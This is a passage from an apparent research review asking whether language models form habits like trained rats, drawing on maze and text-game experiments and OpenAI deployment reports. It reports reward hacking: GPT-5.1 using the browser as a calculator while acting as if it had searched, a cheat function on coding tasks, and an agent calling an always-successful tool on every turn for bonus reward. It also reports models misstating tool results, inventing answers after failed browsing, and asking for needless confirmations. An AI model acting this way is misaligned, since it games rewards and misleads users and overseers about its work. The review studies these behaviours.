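The team came closer to a devaluation test when they changed the prompt for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Encouragement to "really go for it" improved its towers, and the message "your answer doesn't matter, so why bother" made them worse. The model's effort therefore depended somewhat on the stated value of the result, although the discouraging message also invited laziness, and the model could have responded to that without considering what the tower was worth. The team did not test goals that models acquire in training, and it left out reasoning models, which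 tended to invent the results of their own actions.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested a model with 20 billion weights on mazes drawn as text. Rotating or mirroring a maze did not detectably change the model's performance, which suggests that the model used the layout and had no fixed preference for certain moves. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run.

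The team then removed the door and left the key in place. The prompt still explained what keys and doors were for, but the model picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it closer to the key. The model may have learned from text or games to associate keys with progress, or it may have planned as if there were still a door.

Arghal and colleagues argue that behaviour alone cannot establish what a model is pursuing. They trained small programs to read the model's internal activity and recovered a rough map of the maze, including the positions of the model and the goal. The model's moves broadly agreed with this map. The same technique could help explain why a model goes for the key when there is no door. A model whose internal map still contained a door would be planning from a false belief, while one whose map correctly showed no door would look more like it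 was acting from habit.

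## Does a model give up a familiar action that has stopped working?

The model in Arghal and colleagues' maze sometimes fetched a key when there was no longer a door to open. How unreasonable this was is hard to judge, because nobody knows how often keys had mattered in the text the model learned from. To tell whether a model repeats an old action for too long, an experimenter has to know how reliable the action used to be and how long a sensible agent would keep trying it.

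Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues solved this problem by creating all the training data themselves. They trained small language models from scratch on 9 million short text games and nothing else.

### A chest that may have changed

In each game, one to three obstacles block the way out of a room, each with two tools beside it. A locked chest might come with a key and a hammer. In most games the key is the right tool, and it opens the chest four times in five. In a few games the chest has changed, so the key never works and the hammer always does. Every failure produces the same message, "nothing", which could mean bad luck or a changed chest.

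Suppose that 5% of chests have changed. After the key has failed k times, the probability that this chest is one of them is

π(k) = 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2ᵏ)

where 0.2 is the chance that a working key fails. If the player has one try left, the key will work with probability 0.8 × (1 − π) and the hammer with probability π. The hammer is the better bet once π passes 0.44.

| Failures of the key so far | Probability that the chest has changed | Chance that the key works next | Chance that the hammer works next |
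|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 76% | 5% |
| 1 | 21% | 63% | 21% |
| 2 | 57% | 35% | 57% |
| 3 | 87% | 11% | 87% |

So a player is right to try the key again after one failure, and doing so is not a sign of habit. How long a player should persist depends on how reliably the key worked before. If it had worked only half the time, it would still be the better choice after three failures, but if it had always worked, the player should switch after one. The same reasoning may help explain why rats soon stop pressing a lever that used to deliver food every time.

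A scripted player produced the training games. It tried the usual tool first and switched with probability π after each failure. The models learned to copy it closely. After the key failed once, they assigned a probability of 22% to the hammer and the rest to the key, and after two failures they assigned 56% to the hammer.

The models also responded more to failure on rules they had seen more often. Each extra failure changed their choices less for rules that appeared in only 900 games than for rules that appeared in far more. If practice alone made familiar actions rigid, failure should have changed their choices more on the rare rules.

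### What reinforcement learning changed

The team then trained the models with GRPO. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if the model got out of the room within a limit of four to seven moves, and 0 otherwise. Each run had 102,400 attempts. The limit had to be tight because the 20 moves allowed in the original games were enough for every attempt to succeed, which would have left GRPO with nothing to learn from. Similarly, a coding agent with a generous limit may earn full reward however long it struggles with a command that no longer works, so its training would do little to teach it to give up sooner.

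Before the experiment, it was plausible that training had made the models more attached to the key, because the key usually works and so most of the rewarded attempts used it. But switching at the right moment also earns reward, so training might instead have made them more likely to switch when the key stopped working.

Training moved the models towards the better choice, whether that was to stay with the familiar action or switch to the hammer. After one failure, when staying was better, training lowered the probability of choosing the hammer from 22% to 10%. After two failures, when switching was better, training raised it from 56% to 77%. With a less reliable rule, which changed in 30% of games, switching was already better after one failure, and training raised the probability of switching from 67% to 84%. On new problems, training closed between 74% and 95% of the gap in reward between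 the starting models and the best possible player.

Training can make the model more likely to try the key at the start of a game and the hammer after two failed tries, because the text of the game is different by then and the hammer wins more often.

The probabilities that the trained models gave each tool were no longer estimates of whether the chest had changed. They gave the hammer 10% when the chance of a change was 21%, because the reward depends on picking the better tool, not on estimating that chance accurately.

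### When the model had hardly ever seen a switch

In a second set of experiments, the hammer was still the right choice after two failures, but the models' training games rarely included that choice. A stubborn player played most of the 9 million games and kept using the key until the key had failed four times, which is too late to help under the move limit. Depending on the mixture of players, the share of decisions in which the hammer followed two failures ranged from 1 in 23 to 1 in 23,000.

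At the most favourable of seven levels, 21 of 30 runs learned to switch. When switching appeared in 1 of 232 decisions or fewer, none of 90 runs learned it. Reinforcement learning made these models slightly less likely to switch, cutting the already small probability they gave the hammer by a quarter to a half. The key still earned reward in most games, and the models almost never used the hammer, so it had little chance to earn any.

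In 53 of 210 runs, the model learned to switch for all nine tested rules. In 138 it learned to switch for none, and in 19 for only some. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues think the rules share one mechanism inside the network, roughly "if the usual tool fails, try the other one", so that a success with any obstacle strengthens switching for all of them, but they have not looked inside the models to check.

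### Counting the groups that can teach

A group of attempts at a changed chest pushes the model towards the hammer only if at least one attempt switches in time and wins. If a single attempt does this with probability q, a group of N attempts contains at least one with probability

1 − (1 − q)ᴺ

Adding these probabilities over all the groups in a run gives the expected number of successful groups, which the team could calculate before reinforcement learning began. The chance that the model learned to switch was 10% when this number was about 10, 50% when it was about 35, and 90% when it was about 80.

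The count explains why larger groups did worse on the same number of attempts. A run of 102,400 attempts can contain 25,600 groups of 4 or 400 groups of 256. About 5% of chests have changed, which leaves roughly 1,280 useful groups in the first case and 20 in the second. If q is 2%, about 99 of the 1,280 small groups should contain a winning switch. Nearly all of the 20 large groups should contain several, but a second winner in the same group adds little. At the most favourable level, 9 of 10 runs with groups of 4 learned to switch, compared with 1 of 10 with groups of 256.

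The count also explains why the models that never learned to switch could do so with more attempts. At a switch rate of 1 in 232, the original number of attempts produced too few successful groups. When the team gave 20 runs four or eight times as many attempts, 15 learned to switch, close to the 15.1 predicted from the count. For a switch ten times rarer, about half the runs should succeed with 40 times the original number of attempts.

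Repeating the same problems also helped. With groups of 256, only 1 of 10 runs learned to switch when it saw 400 problems once each, but all 10 did when they saw the same 400 problems eight times. The benefit extended to unfamiliar problems. In a related comparison, the chance of a winning switch on those problems grew 2.5-fold within 100 updates when training problems came back eight times, and fell to 0.7 of its starting value when they never came back. Restarting from the original model lost progress. When the same amount of training was divided among eight fresh starts, 3 of 10 models learned to switch at least once, compared with 9 of 10 when it was spent on one continuous run.

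The figure of 35 groups is specific to this small setup. The team repeated its tests under twelve changes to the training method. The number of groups always predicted success better than the number of attempts or problems, but the number of groups needed varied. Dividing the advantage by its standard deviation, as DeepSeek and the K2 Team do, raised it by about half, and a lower learning rate doubled or tripled it. The models had at most 85 million weights, and the language of the games has 108 words.

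If the count holds more widely, it should apply to unwanted actions too. Training would then spread a cheat that wins in enough groups and remove one that the model almost never tries. *SimHack* (2026) describes a forecast of this kind for programming tasks, which estimates how much rewarding a cheat on each training problem would increase cheating on the others. In one of the highest-ranked problems, the task is to find a minimum number of steps, and the model cheats with a function that returns its input, except when the input is 1.

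### How close is the puzzle to the animal test?

A changed chest is a more severe contingency test than free food. If using the other tool counts as "no action", ΔP for the key is 0.8 − 0 = 0.8 in a normal game and 0 − 1 = −1 in a changed one, while free food lowers ΔP only to zero.

However, a rat in the contingency test has never known its action to stop working, whereas the models had encountered changed chests in hundreds of thousands of games. Giving up the key could therefore itself be a practised response, with the sight of two failures triggering use of the hammer. A well-trained stimulus–response association would be enough to pass this test perfectly. To find out whether a model uses the hammer because doing so lets it leave the room, an experimenter would have to make leaving undesirable. There is hardly any way to communicate that change to these models, because their vocabulary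 is only the 108 words of their games.

The stubborn models fit the other half of the definition better, since they kept using a tool that had stopped producing its result. But more training made these models flexible, whereas it made Adams's rats insensitive to devaluation. The models are closer to the rats that ignored devaluation after only two training sessions.

Evidence from larger models is mixed. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues cite studies in which language models kept following the familiar rules of a puzzle game after the rules had changed, programming models struggled to use a software library after its interface changed, and reasoning models followed familiar patterns instead of explicit instructions. They also cite a study in which reinforcement learning made agents explore more in a gambling task. None of the studies in which agents faced changed rules tested the same model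 before and after reinforcement learning, so they cannot show whether reward made the models keep using familiar actions.

The team also ran a preliminary test on OLMo-3-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights and ordinary pretraining. They told it that even the right tool fails about 20% of the time, then described a single failure. Its average probability of switching tools was 95% when it had only a weak expectation about the right tool and 74% when it had a strong one. A player who thought that only 5% of rules had changed would have tried again, so if anything, this model seems too quick to give up. However, the prompt may have suggested that something was wrong. Checkpoints from the developers' further training switched more than the base model. The team could not use the model in the main experiment because it often replied with moves that the game did not allow.

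### Behaviour that outlives its reward

A released model's weights are fixed, so an odd behaviour that persists after the rewards have ended isn't necessarily a habit. Calling it a habit would require showing that the model keeps doing it even when it has been told, or can see, that the behaviour no longer achieves anything.

Odd behaviour can also still be earning reward. *Learning to Present* (2026) describes an agent trained with GRPO to make slide presentations. Every successful use of a tool earned a bonus of 0.01, and one tool, which reviewed the slides, always reported success. After 1,000 updates, the agent called this tool on all 35 of its turns and made no slides. The calls earned 0.35 points in total, though an observer would probably have thought of a compulsive habit. Nobody removed the bonus to see whether the calls would stop.

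*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), a wider survey, reports that every leading model it tested exploited flaws in its instructions, Grok 4 most often and the Claude models least. It also reports that reinforcement learning for reasoning substantially increased the rate. Exploiting a flaw usually produces a better apparent result in the test itself, so here too a model that does it may well be pursuing that result rather than acting from habit.

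### The browser as a calculator

GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in November 2025, sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had done a search. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues call this calculator hacking in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They describe it as a new form of reward hacking, and as the only significant new kind of misbehaviour they know of in ChatGPT conversations between August 2025 and March 2026. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), it was the most frequent misaligned behaviour measured in GPT-5.1.

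Later models still did it. The team had another model read samples of real conversations, including the hidden reasoning, and label each kind of misbehaviour. The team also forecast the rates for GPT-5.4 by having it write new replies in old conversations with GPT-5.2.

| Behaviour, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using the browser as a calculator | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
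| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Misstating what a tool returned | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |

At the highest of these rates, GPT-5.4 used the browser as a calculator about once in 2,800 replies. The forecast was 21 times too low, the worst error among the 20 categories. Williams and colleagues attribute it mainly to differences between the software in their simulation and what real users get. The behaviour therefore seems to depend heavily on the model's surroundings. This could be a sign of habit, since rats also lose a habit when they press the same lever in an unfamiliar box. But the model could equally have been using the browser for a reason, and had less reason to use it in the simulation.

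Neither of OpenAI's two reports identifies the reward that taught the behaviour, so it is hard to classify, and at least three explanations fit. The model might open the browser because a browser can do sums accurately, which would be goal-directed if slightly strange. It might expect graders to approve of answers that seem to rest on research, which would be reward-seeking. Or training might have linked a certain kind of question directly to a browser call, which would make the call a habit. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) lists the behaviour under the name "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations". The name implies a purpose, but the company's researchers chose it, and it does not show that they tested for that purpose.

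The increase from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 does not settle the question either, because the models were trained differently and later training may have kept rewarding the browser calls. The needless confirmations, which OpenAI also first reported in GPT-5.1, became rarer over the same period.

A helpful experiment would be to say in the prompt that browser calls count against the answer, and to offer a separate calculator. A model that used the browser to get accurate sums would switch to the calculator, and one that used it to get approval should stop if it believed the rule. A model that kept opening the browser while correctly stating the rule would be acting much more like Adams's overtrained rats. The experimenter could separate the first two explanations by offering the calculator without mentioning how browser calls count.

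OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a test that comes close to breaking the link between browsing and its result. The questions require the browser, but every browser call returns an error. The test measures whether the model then deceives the user, for instance by inventing what it found. This does not show whether the model gave up browsing, since it could stop at once and still invent an answer. A companion test removed the images from questions about charts, and GPT-5.2 answered these questions more readily than earlier models did. Some of the prompts demanded a strict format, such as a single whole number, and the model had followed that instruction instead of admitting that the image was missing, so its answers were not necessarily an automatic response to a question.

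### Goblins

In the best-documented example, the word "goblin" became 175% more frequent in ChatGPT's answers after the release of GPT-5.1, and "gremlin" became 52% more frequent, mostly as playful metaphors (OpenAI, *Where the goblins came from*, 2026). OpenAI later traced much of the increase to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of all answers but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin". Answers in that style therefore used the word nearly 80 times as often as other answers did.

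During reinforcement learning, OpenAI used a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style. In 76.2% of the sets of tasks OpenAI checked, this reward scored answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same task. The company applied the reward only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy style, but the words also became more common without that prompt, by nearly the same proportion. The switching rule in the puzzle study similarly spread to obstacles on which the model had never tried it.

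Supervised training may also have strengthened the words through repetition alone, without any reward, as in Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig's model of habit. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins in GPT-5.5's supervised training data, and says that models' own answers can end up in such data. If the examples came from earlier models, each generation was trained to repeat the previous one's words.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins became rarer in GPT-5.4. They became more common again in GPT-5.5, which never offered the personality to users. GPT-5.5 had begun training before the company found the cause and removed the reward, so the increase may have come from that reward rather than from an action that continued after losing its purpose.

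It is undecided whether the goblins meet the animal definition of a habit, because no one compared the behaviour before and after changing the value of its result. OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt of its programming tool, Codex, to suppress the goblins. But an instruction that names the forbidden words tests whether a model can follow an order, which many people with a habit can also do while they are paying attention. A closer counterpart to spoiling the pellets would be to tell the model that the user finds whimsical metaphors irritating, without mentioning creatures. A model that chose its metaphors for their effect on the reader would drop the goblins along with the rest of the whimsy. If only the goblins remained, that would be good evidence of a habit.
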